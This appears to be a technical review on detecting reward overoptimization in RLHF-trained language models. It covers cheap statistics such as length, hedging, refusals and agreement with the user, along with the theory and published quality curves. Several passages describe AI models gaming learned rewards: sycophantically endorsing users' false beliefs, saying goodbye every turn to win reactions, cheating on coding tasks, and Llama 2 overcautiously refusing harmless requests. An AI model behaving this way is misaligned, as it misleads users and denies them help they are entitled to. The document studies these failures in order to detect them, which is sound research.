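# Cheap behavioral statistics as early warnings of reward overoptimization in language models

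## Learned rewards, overoptimization and the statistics proposed as alarms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF helped turn text predictors into usable chat assistants, and developers still use it alongside newer methods that check answers automatically. A persistent weakness is overoptimization, in which the answers get worse past some point in training while the score keeps rising.

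Developers can read the score at every training step because it drives the training. Quality is harder to measure because someone has to pay people to read answers. This has led to interest in cheap statistics, which a short program can compute from the answers alone by counting, matching strings or running a small classifier. The five main candidates are output length, hedging, refusals, lexical diversity and agreement with the user. If one of them reliably shifted before quality fell, it would give developers an early warning.

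### From human comparisons to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a three-step method that later work has largely kept. The task was to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). First, paid labelers read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The public dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. Second, to build a reward model, the researchers took a language model already tuned on human-written summaries, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to give a higher number to the summary the labeler had picked. Third, they trained the summarizer to write summaries that the reward model scores higher.

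For a post $x$ with a preferred summary $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, the second step minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. So a developer can't tell how good an answer is from a score of 3.1 alone, or from the level of the curve.

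The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The proxy reward is the learned score that the policy is trained to raise. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling can both overoptimize this reward. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores the whole answer once, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. In best-of-n sampling, which is simpler, the policy writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing any parameters.

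### KL divergence and the penalty on it

Both methods move the distribution of answers away from where it started, and KL divergence measures how far. It is calculated by dividing the probability of an answer written by the trained policy under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, then averaging the logarithm of this ratio over many such answers. The result is in nats. At zero the two policies are identical. At 1 nat a typical answer is about 2.7 times as probable as it was at the start, and at 10 nats it is about 22,000 times as probable. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the KL divergence with the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

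Training usually subtracts a penalty on this quantity. Stiennon and colleagues maximized

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ the policy it started as, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. They gave two reasons. The penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps answers close to the kind on which the reward model trained, where its scores have some claim to be right. A trainer can fix $\beta$, or, as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), vary it during the run to hold the divergence at a chosen value.

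The penalty is a limited safeguard. In Gao and colleagues' runs, quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty, so the penalty's effect was "akin to early stopping". They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Why the score is only a proxy

A reward model can mispredict the preferences of the people who labeled its data, because it has limited capacity and was trained on a small, narrow set of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked how often other people and the reward model rated the edited version higher. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but their larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Length was a shortcut, a feature that the proxy reward overvalues. *Real-Time Aligned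 Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shows another shortcut, apologies, in a reward model that had come to give high scores to answers containing them.

The labels themselves can also be poor measures of quality. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that human raters tended to favor answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). A reward model that copied those raters perfectly would still reward flattery. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the reward model learned from the "love" reactions that users leave on messages, which they tend to leave when a conversation is ending. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the original model to 2.8% in the most heavily optimized one, which sometimes said goodbye at every turn. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy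 reward in a way that doesn't serve the task. Overoptimization is the resulting decline in average quality. A string search can easily detect this case, but only if someone thinks to search for "bye".

In the 2026 lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert stresses that an overoptimized policy gets better at earning the proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones. This differs from overfitting in the usual sense, so measuring the proxy reward on held-out prompts won't reveal the problem.

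What people did notice, in early chat models, was a set of habits. Lambert lists these as common signs of overoptimization:

- stock phrases such as "As an AI language model..." and "Certainly!..."
- uninformative answers, through repetition or hedging
- pandering to the user, through self-doubt, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and over-apologizing
- refusals of harmless requests

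Four of the five statistics are attempts to count something on this list. The fifth, length, comes from his examples of overoptimized behavior, which include verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without helping more. The list has hedging going up, but these confident-sounding answers suggest it goes down. An alarm on hedging must therefore be set for one direction in advance, or cover both and produce more false alarms. The list is also retrospective. It records how overoptimized models sounded, but not whether the habits appeared before or after quality fell.

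### The five statistics on one answer

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to eat rice that sat out overnight, and the policy answers, "It might be fine, but it might not be. I think it might be best to throw the rice out."

| Statistic | Rule | Value for this answer | Work beyond the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | Count the tokens | 23, if each of the 20 words and 3 punctuation marks is one token | None |
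| Hedging | Matches with a fixed list of phrases, per hundred words | "might" three times and "I think" once: 4 in 20 words, or 20 per hundred | A string search |
| Refusal rate | Share of prompts whose answers match phrases such as "I cannot" | No match, so this prompt adds nothing to the count | Answers to a fixed set of prompts |
| Distinct-n | Unique n-word sequences divided by all n-word sequences | 14 of 20 single words (0.70); 16 of 19 word pairs (0.84) | A count |
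| Agreement with the user | Share of questions on which the answer changes to match a view the user has stated | Needs a second answer | Two answers per question, and a way to read the verdict |

For the last row, the program asks again and adds "I'm sure it's fine." If the policy now answers that the rice is fine to eat, the verdict has moved to the user's view, which counts as a change. The rate is the number of changes divided by the number of questions whose first answer went against the user's view. Some verdicts would flip anyway because the policy samples its answers, so a careful version also asks the plain question twice and subtracts the rate of flips between those two answers.

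String matching is crude. A case-insensitive search for "may" also finds the month, and a search for "I cannot" misses a refusal that politely changes the subject. The refusal rate also depends heavily on the prompts, since some requests should be refused. Measuring overcaution requires harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as those in the test set XSTest. The best-known example of overcaution is from Llama 2, a 2023 chat model from Meta, which refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. The refusal began with "I cannot provide instructions", so a string match would have caught it.

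Distinct-n has a subtler defect. Researchers usually compute it over a whole batch of answers, as *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) does, by pooling the unique sequences and dividing by the total. But longer text reuses common words, so the ratio falls as answers lengthen even if the writing is no more repetitive. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) proposes dividing the number of distinct words by the number one would expect in a text of that length. If every word in a vocabulary of size $V$ were equally likely, a text of $C$ words would contain on average

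$$V\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]$$

distinct words, and this serves as the yardstick. Without some such correction, an alarm on length and an alarm on diversity may be the same alarm twice.

These statistics cost very little to collect. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) describes how standard training software already logs average answer length and KL divergence, so token count needs no extra measurement. Hedging and distinct-n need only a pass over text the run has already produced. Measuring refusals and agreement requires generating some extra answers, but nobody has to read them. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference judgment at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of a judgment from a strong language model at under a cent.

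The cost of human comparisons adds up quickly because people disagree. Even the researchers on the Reddit project agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. By a standard sample-size calculation, telling a policy that wins 60% of comparisons from one that wins 55% takes about 1,500 comparisons for each policy. That costs $1,500 to $15,000 or more for every saved version a developer wants to check.

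### What an alarm has to do

An alarm is a rule that fires when a behavioral statistic crosses a threshold set in advance. Von Csefalvay suggests investigating when average length moves more than 30% from its value before reinforcement learning. The lead time is the number of training steps, or nats of KL divergence, between the alarm and the decline in quality it is meant to warn of. An alarm is false if quality doesn't then fall in that run or on that prompt. Von Csefalvay also writes that changes in length often precede more obvious failures by hundreds of steps, but gives no data for this and doesn't say how often length changes in runs that turn out fine.

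A sufficiently sensitive length alarm would have stopped a successful run when Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarizers. The models learned to write longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, provides a useful example of how to report such a rule, although the reward came from fixed rules and the warning signal was not one of the five statistics. Wang trained language-model agents with an added reward for predicting what they would observe next, and many runs collapsed to near-zero success. The paper reports both the rule's lead time and its false alarms, the two numbers that matter. The rule fired 13 to 73 steps before all three collapses held out for testing, and at most once among eleven healthy training configurations.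 These samples are small, and one false alarm in eleven is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 41%. The one healthy configuration that set off the alarm later scored below the baseline in a fuller evaluation, so it may not have been a false alarm.

Testing a warning signal requires healthy runs as well as collapsing ones. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) tracked a candidate signal in world models, networks that learn to predict an environment so that an agent can plan in it. An earlier version reported a correlation of −0.71 between the signal and performance, based on one run. Over more runs, the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79. Both the collapsing and the healthy runs included positive and negative correlations, so no single threshold on the signal could be interpreted the same way across runs.

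Measuring lead times also requires repeated runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems with exploitable loopholes and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheat. They repeated each training recipe with different random seeds. The median onset across five runs differed from the median across five other runs of the same recipe by about 24% on average. If the timing of quality declines varies similarly, a lead time from a single run is weak evidence about other runs.

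Finally, an alarm has to outperform simpler rules, the most obvious of which is to stop at a fixed KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues optimized two policies of different sizes against the same reward model, quality peaked at almost the same divergence in both, so a developer who had watched one run would have known roughly where to stop the other. The rule does not carry over from best-of-n to reinforcement learning, which needs far more divergence for the same improvement, and a new reward model may also move the peak. A behavioral statistic could be more useful than the fixed rule in those cases, but a study has to compare the two to show that it is.

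### Three events that go by the name of decline

An alarm's lead time depends on which event counts as the decline, and studies use at least three different events. In a hypothetical run, a larger reward model's score peaks at step 400, a length alarm fires at step 500, and users start complaining about the version saved at step 900. The alarm is 100 steps late relative to the peak in the score, but 400 steps early relative to the version users complained about.

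The first event is a fall in the score of a "gold" reward model. Gao and colleagues introduced this arrangement for language models because human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed. They had a reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized the policy against the smaller models. The gold score serves as the reference score, meaning the better measure of quality that a study takes as its standard. It is exact and available at every step, which makes it ideal for timing the fall. But the gold model was itself trained on human comparisons, and if it also overvalues length, its score can keep rising when readers would already see padding.

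Other studies identify overoptimization by a fall in the score from a judge, a separate language model instructed to grade or compare answers. Judges are cheap enough to run on every saved version of a policy, and Lambert describes AI feedback as having low noise and high bias. The biases again include a preference for longer answers, and two public leaderboards that use such judges, AlpacaEval and WildBench, had to add corrections for it. If a policy starts padding its answers, the score from an uncorrected judge may not fall, and the study will then count a length alarm as false even though human readers would have found the answers worse.

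The third event, and the one a developer most wants to forestall, is people noticing the overoptimization. In a controlled study, Stiennon and colleagues asked paid labelers to compare summaries from policies trained with weaker and stronger penalties. Light optimization helped, while heavy optimization left the reward model's scores anti-correlated with human preference. This is direct evidence that people can see overoptimization, but because the policies were trained separately, it doesn't show when the decline occurs within a single run. Outside the laboratory, what happens depends on who is looking and how they respond. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, Lambert recounts, expert testers had said that the model "felt off".

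## Theory: when a statistic can move before quality falls

Training maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty on KL divergence. If the limits of the network and the training algorithm are ignored, this problem has an exact solution, which is the starting policy with every answer's probability reweighted by its reward:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

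Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r$ is the proxy reward, and $Z_\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimization strength $\lambda$ is $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. If one answer scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 2.7 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 20 at $\lambda = 3$. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proves that this policy is the only one that maximizes the objective. Real training only approximates it, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) notes that the usual algorithms do so when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model.

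### The covariance rule

As $\lambda$ grows, the logarithm of an answer's probability changes at the rate $r - E_\lambda[r]$, its reward minus the current average reward. Answers that score above average gain probability and the rest lose it. Multiplying each answer's change in probability by its value of a statistic $s$, and adding up over all answers, gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}E_\lambda[s] = E_\lambda\big[s\,(r-E_\lambda[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(s,r)$$

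The average of any statistic rises at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward, among answers that the current policy writes to the same prompt. Correlations across prompts don't contribute, so answers won't get longer just because hard questions get long answers and high scores. This rule closely resembles the Price equation of 1970 in biology, in which the average of a trait rises if the trait covaries with fitness, as *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023) explains.

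Replacing $s$ with $r$ gives the variance of $r$, which can't be negative, so the proxy reward never falls. Replacing $s$ with quality $q$ gives $\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(q,r)$. Overoptimization therefore starts when this covariance turns negative, which means that among the answers the policy now writes, the higher-scoring ones tend to be worse. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the same condition, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find where quality peaks in a softened form of best-of-n sampling.

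In theory, early warnings are possible because a statistic correlated with $r$ moves from the first step of optimization, while the covariance between $q$ and $r$ takes some optimization to remove. That covariance starts out positive for any reward model that has learned anything useful. A developer can predict which statistics will move first, and in which direction, by sampling several answers per prompt before training and scoring them with the reward model.

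The rule is stated in terms of $\lambda$, but developers track progress in training steps. When $\lambda$ is small, KL divergence is about $\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)/2$. KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in the reinforcement learning runs that Gao and colleagues did without a KL penalty. If the reweighting model describes those runs fairly well, $\lambda$ was roughly proportional to the number of steps early in training.

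Sometimes quality falls from the first step of optimization, so no statistic can give early warning. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, ran best-of-n with 13 reward models on five tasks, using correctness as the reference score. Failures were rare and mostly confined to one set of programming problems. But on those problems, three reward models reduced correctness even with only two programs to choose from, and with 32 the loss was 8 to 17 percentage points.

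### An illustration with answer length

The numbers in this example are invented. Let $s$ be the length of an answer, measured in standard deviations from the starting average, and let it follow a standard normal distribution, $N(0,1)$. The reward model rewards only length, so $r = s$. True quality is $q = s - 0.25s^2$, so extra length helps up to two standard deviations above the average and hurts after that.

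Reweighting $N(0,1)$ by $e^{\lambda s}$ gives $N(\lambda,1)$, so mean length is $\lambda$ and KL divergence is $\lambda^2/2$. The average of $s^2$ is $\lambda^2+1$, so quality has gained $\lambda - 0.25\lambda^2$ since the start. The covariance of quality with the proxy is $1 - 0.5\lambda$, which reaches zero at $\lambda = 2$. In the table, answers start at an average of 200 words with a standard deviation of 50.

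| λ | Mean length (words) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in quality if q = s − 0.25s² | Gain in quality if q = s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 250 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 300 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 350 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 400 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

An alarm set at one standard deviation fires at 250 words. By then, quality has reached 75% of its peak gain, and the peak is still 1.5 nats away. An alarm set at a tenth of a standard deviation fires after 0.005 nats, when quality has reached about 10% of that gain. An average over 1,000 answers is precise enough to support a threshold that low, so long lead times are easy to get, but a developer who stops training when such an early alarm fires gives up most of the benefit of training.

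In the last column, quality is just $q = s$. Length follows exactly the same path as before, but quality never falls. The policy writes the same answers with the same probabilities in both cases, and only what readers want differs. Hedging, lexical diversity and any other count would therefore also be identical. To tell the cases apart, a developer has to get some of the long answers rated, or know from earlier runs how often quality fell after growth like this.

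The example also makes the alarm look better than it should by assuming that the statistic is perfectly correlated with the proxy. Suppose the reward is still normal with $q = r - 0.25r^2$, so quality still peaks at 2 nats, but the statistic is jointly normal with $r$ with correlation $\rho$. The statistic then moves $\rho\lambda$ standard deviations, and the one-standard-deviation alarm fires at $1/(2\rho^2)$ nats. For a correlation of 0.7, that is about 1 nat. At 0.5, the alarm fires exactly at the peak, and at 0.3 it fires at 5.6 nats, when quality has lost about 44% of its peak gain.

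*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that a policy that has moved $K$ nats can raise a normally distributed reward by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The same argument works for length, and it implies that shifting any normally distributed statistic by one standard deviation requires at least half a nat.

### Errors that shrink the gains without reversing them

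Whether quality ever falls depends on the pattern of the reward model's errors. Write the proxy as $r = q + z$, where $z$ is the error. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(q,r) = \mathrm{Var}_\lambda(q) + \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(q,z)$$

Quality falls only when the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first, which means the reward model overrates bad answers by enough to outweigh the real differences between good and bad ones. If the error is independent of quality, the second term starts at zero and stays there, because $e^{\lambda(q+z)}$ splits into a factor for $q$ and a factor for $z$, so reweighting leaves the two independent. Independent noise therefore never makes quality fall in this model.

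Gao and colleagues call this case regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They give the expected quality of an answer with a given proxy reward as

$$E[q\mid r] = E[q] + \big(r - E[q] - E[z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

This is exact if $q$ and $z$ are independent and both normal, and approximately right if $q$ is normal and the noise stays within a narrow range. When noise and quality have equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy reward is a gain in quality.

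A length alarm works badly if raters preferred longer answers for reasons unrelated to quality, so that the reward model's error is length itself. Training then makes answers both longer and better from the first step, and the alarm is false however long the run lasts. Gao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which informative answers tend to be long and the reward model learns to reward length. Selecting for length produces longer answers without improving them, but the rest of the reward can still make them better.

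Gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments rose and then fell, so independent normal noise can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes answers outside the range that the reward model learned from. Their example is a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better, as in the illustration above. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same breakdown in a traffic simulation, where a policy earned a high proxy reward by stopping cars indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers rarely do.

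Quality can also fall without any such blind spot. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can do worse than random choice if the noise in the proxy's scores averages zero at every level of quality but is most spread out for bad answers. With enough candidates, the winner comes from the kind of answer with the noisiest scores. In one of their simulated failures, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so good accuracy on ordinary comparisons is weak evidence that best-of-n will work.

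### When a few answers carry the reward

The argument about independent noise needs the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ to be finite. This average is infinite if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very high score shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can then reach any average reward, however high, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, and that its quality may be no better than the starting policy's.

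A policy can raise its average reward while barely changing its distribution by making extreme scores less rare. Suppose, as another invented example, that the probability of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for large $t$. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises its average reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the original policy. The other 99.9% of its answers come from practically the same distribution as before. If answers can't exceed 1,000 words, average length changes by at most one word, and the refusal rate changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. These changes would be too small to trigger an alarm on either average, and the KL divergence would be too small to trigger a rule that stops training at a fixed value.

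In best-of-n sampling, the same kind of error makes quality visibly rise and then fall. Gui and colleagues show that when quality is bounded and the noise is independent, quality keeps improving under normal noise, levels off under Laplace noise, which has somewhat heavier tails, and eventually returns to its starting average under heavy-tailed noise. In their simulations, quality started to fall within 512 candidates in the heaviest-tailed cases but was still rising in a milder one.

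So far there is little evidence that reward models have such heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised average reward by less than 0.03. They suspect that Gao and colleagues saw declines because reward errors weren't independent of quality. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, though, and other reward models may differ. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, limits the influence of extreme answers.

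A milder version of the problem can occur without a heavy tail. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a policy that rarely writes a bad answer, trained on a judge that overrates bad answers by a fixed margin. If one answer in 1,000 is bad initially and the margin is one point, the bad share rises to 2% at $\lambda = 3$, 13% at $\lambda = 5$ and 52% at $\lambda = 7$. Quality falls from the first step, but for a long time too slightly for people to notice.

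A string search could be very useful here if the bad answers share a phrase. At $\lambda = 3$, it would find about 20 cases in 1,000 answers instead of one. If the policy otherwise wins 60% of human comparisons and the bad answers always lose, its win rate has dropped by only about one point, and detecting that takes more than 25,000 comparisons per policy. The phrase count rises at the same time as quality falls, but the rise can be detected long before the drop in win rate.

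### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy has the most developed theory of any of the statistics. Shapira and colleagues consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false. They let $g$ be 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and prove that

$$E_\lambda[g]-E_0[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(g,e^{\lambda r}\big)}{Z_\lambda}$$

The covariance rule gives the current slope from the current policy's answers, while this formula gives the total change since the start from the starting policy's answers alone. Integrating the slope from 0 to $\lambda$ gives the same total, which is approximately $\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(g,r)$ when optimization is weak. In that case, agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. The change also scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting share of agreeing answers, so agreement will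 change little at first if the starting policy almost never gives in to the user.

Under stronger optimization, the average score is no longer enough to predict how the agreement rate will move, because $e^{\lambda r}$ gives so much weight to the highest rewards. Suppose half of the starting answers agree with the user and half correct the user. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5. The agreement rate falls from 50% to 40% at $\lambda = 0.5$, then climbs to 81% at $\lambda = 1.5$. A developer who saw only the first part of this run would conclude that training was reducing sycophancy.

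The bias starts with the raters. Shapira and colleagues show that if the reward model can match raters' preferences exactly, it favors agreement on average when the mean log-odds of a rater choosing the agreeing answer over the correcting one is above zero. Raters can prefer agreement on most pairs without meeting this condition. For example, if they prefer agreement 55% of the time on nine pairs in ten but reject it 95% of the time on the tenth, the reward model will favor correction on average.

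To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which the user pushes a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then ran best-of-n with a different model. As n increased, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model had scored agreeing answers higher, and fell on the others. This is good evidence that a developer can predict the direction of the change before optimizing. A single agreement rate for all prompts can hide a problem, because the rise and the fall partly cancel out.

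On prompts where the user is wrong, agreeing is an error, so the agreement rate can't move before quality falls on those prompts. It may well move before overall quality does, or before users complain. On ordinary prompts, the user is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preference data and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, with the largest margins often in cases where agreement was appropriate. An alarm based on all agreement would fire when a policy learns to stop contradicting users who are correct, so the test questions should be ones where the user is known to be wrong.

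## Published curves of reward against quality

In theory, quality can rise throughout training, level off, or rise and then fall. To see which happens in real language models, researchers plot the proxy reward and a reference score against the amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues published the first systematic set of these curves in 2022, and most later studies are based on their design.

### Two formulas for the gold score

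Gao and colleagues used their 6-billion-parameter gold model to label 100,000 comparisons. They kept a tenth for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The labels were less noisy than human ones because they always favored the answer with the higher gold-model score.

Two short formulas fitted the gold score well. In both, $d$ is the square root of KL divergence, so 9 nats is $d = 3$, and $R$ is the gain in gold score since the start. For best-of-n sampling,

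$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gains. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. The gold score peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n,

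$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

The second formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails at the very start of training, as Gao and colleagues note.

Both curves are flat near the top. By the first formula, quality stays within 4% of its maximum from 0.64 to 1.44 times the KL divergence at the peak. By the second, the range is 0.53 to 1.68 times. A study can therefore measure the height of a peak quite well but badly misjudge the KL divergence where it occurs, and the lead time of any alarm is then uncertain by a similar amount.

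Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, or 5.9 nats of divergence. When they then sampled 60,000 answers, or 10.0 nats, the curve continued much as the formula predicted. The extra 4 nats took 60 times as many answers. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) treats the usual formula for best-of-n divergence, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, as an upper bound. The true divergence is lower if the policy often writes the same answer twice, as it might for a question with a one-word answer.

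*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) derives the same shape for small amounts of optimization. Starting from the reweighted policy of the previous section, it shows that quality changes by about $A\sqrt{K} + BK$ at $K$ nats, which is the best-of-n formula with $\alpha = A$ and $\beta = -B$. The invented length example in that section fits the formula exactly, with $\alpha = \sqrt{2}$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so quality peaks at 2 nats.

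Choi and colleagues estimate $A$ and $B$ before any optimization, from items that several people have rated. This would be a convenient way to predict a peak, but they test the forecast only up to 0.1 nats. They also warn that a negative $B$ means the gains are starting to level off, which need not lead to a decline. The policy they trained achieved about half the gain of the idealized one at the same divergence, as scored by a reward model.

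### Curves scored by people

Only a few of these curves use human ratings. One comes from policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained separately, with weaker and stronger KL penalties, against an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Three of the policies they list for this reward model had KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the starting policy, and the one they use to illustrate overoptimization had 250. The curve has one point per policy, so it can only place the start of the decline in quality between two neighboring policies. They thank 36 contractors for the labels, usually collected one per comparison, and found that labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time.

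They also had people score summaries chosen by best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, or 6.6 nats. They optimized both reward models and ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner and much lower with ROUGE than with the reward models. ROUGE takes little compute, but its link with quality weakened as the policy improved. It matched labelers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, after training on human feedback.

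The same tables come close to measuring the covariance that, in theory, determines when quality starts to fall. Among pairs of summaries from the larger supervised model, the larger reward model picked the one people preferred 69.7% of the time. Among pairs from the policy trained against it, which had moved 14 nats, the figure was 62.3%. Higher scores still went with better summaries, so this policy's quality had probably not peaked. Part of the drop may reflect harder comparisons, because agreement between labelers also fell, from about 71% to 60%. Tracking the reward model's accuracy would be a fairly direct way to anticipate overoptimization, but it requires human labels at every checkpoint (saved version of the policy).

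The other main human-scored curve comes from *AlpacaFarm*, by Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023). They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The 16 crowdworkers they selected (13 according to the paper's limitations section) compared the model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The trained model's win rate rose from 44% before reinforcement learning to a peak of 55% somewhere between steps 40 and 80 of a 390-step run, then fell.

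Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, two checkpoints have to differ by nearly 5 points before the difference is statistically significant, so a single round of ratings might not reveal a drop that erased 40% of the gain. Scoring one checkpoint cost $242, so scoring every tenth step would have cost about $9,400 and still left most neighboring checkpoints indistinguishable. By contrast, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* used a gold reward model to score 10% of all training samples over 600 steps.

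Dubois and colleagues also show how much the choice of labels matters. They repeated the experiment with one GPT-4 prompt in place of people, both to label the training comparisons and to judge the results. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters about as often as another person did, yet overoptimization disappeared. GPT-4 rated best-of-1,024 much higher than PPO, whereas people had found the opposite. The main reason seems to be that GPT-4's labels were too consistent, because overoptimization returned when the researchers randomly flipped 25% of the labels used to train the reward model. A developer who relied on the GPT-4 judge would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

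### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the starting policy does. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of the KL constraint. The reference score was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

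Quality showed the same rise and fall with all three methods. With a weak constraint, most runs did best within the first 25% of an epoch (one pass through the data), then got worse as KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model started getting worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted them about equally well. Data like these aren't enough to tell which formula is right, even though the two peak in different places.

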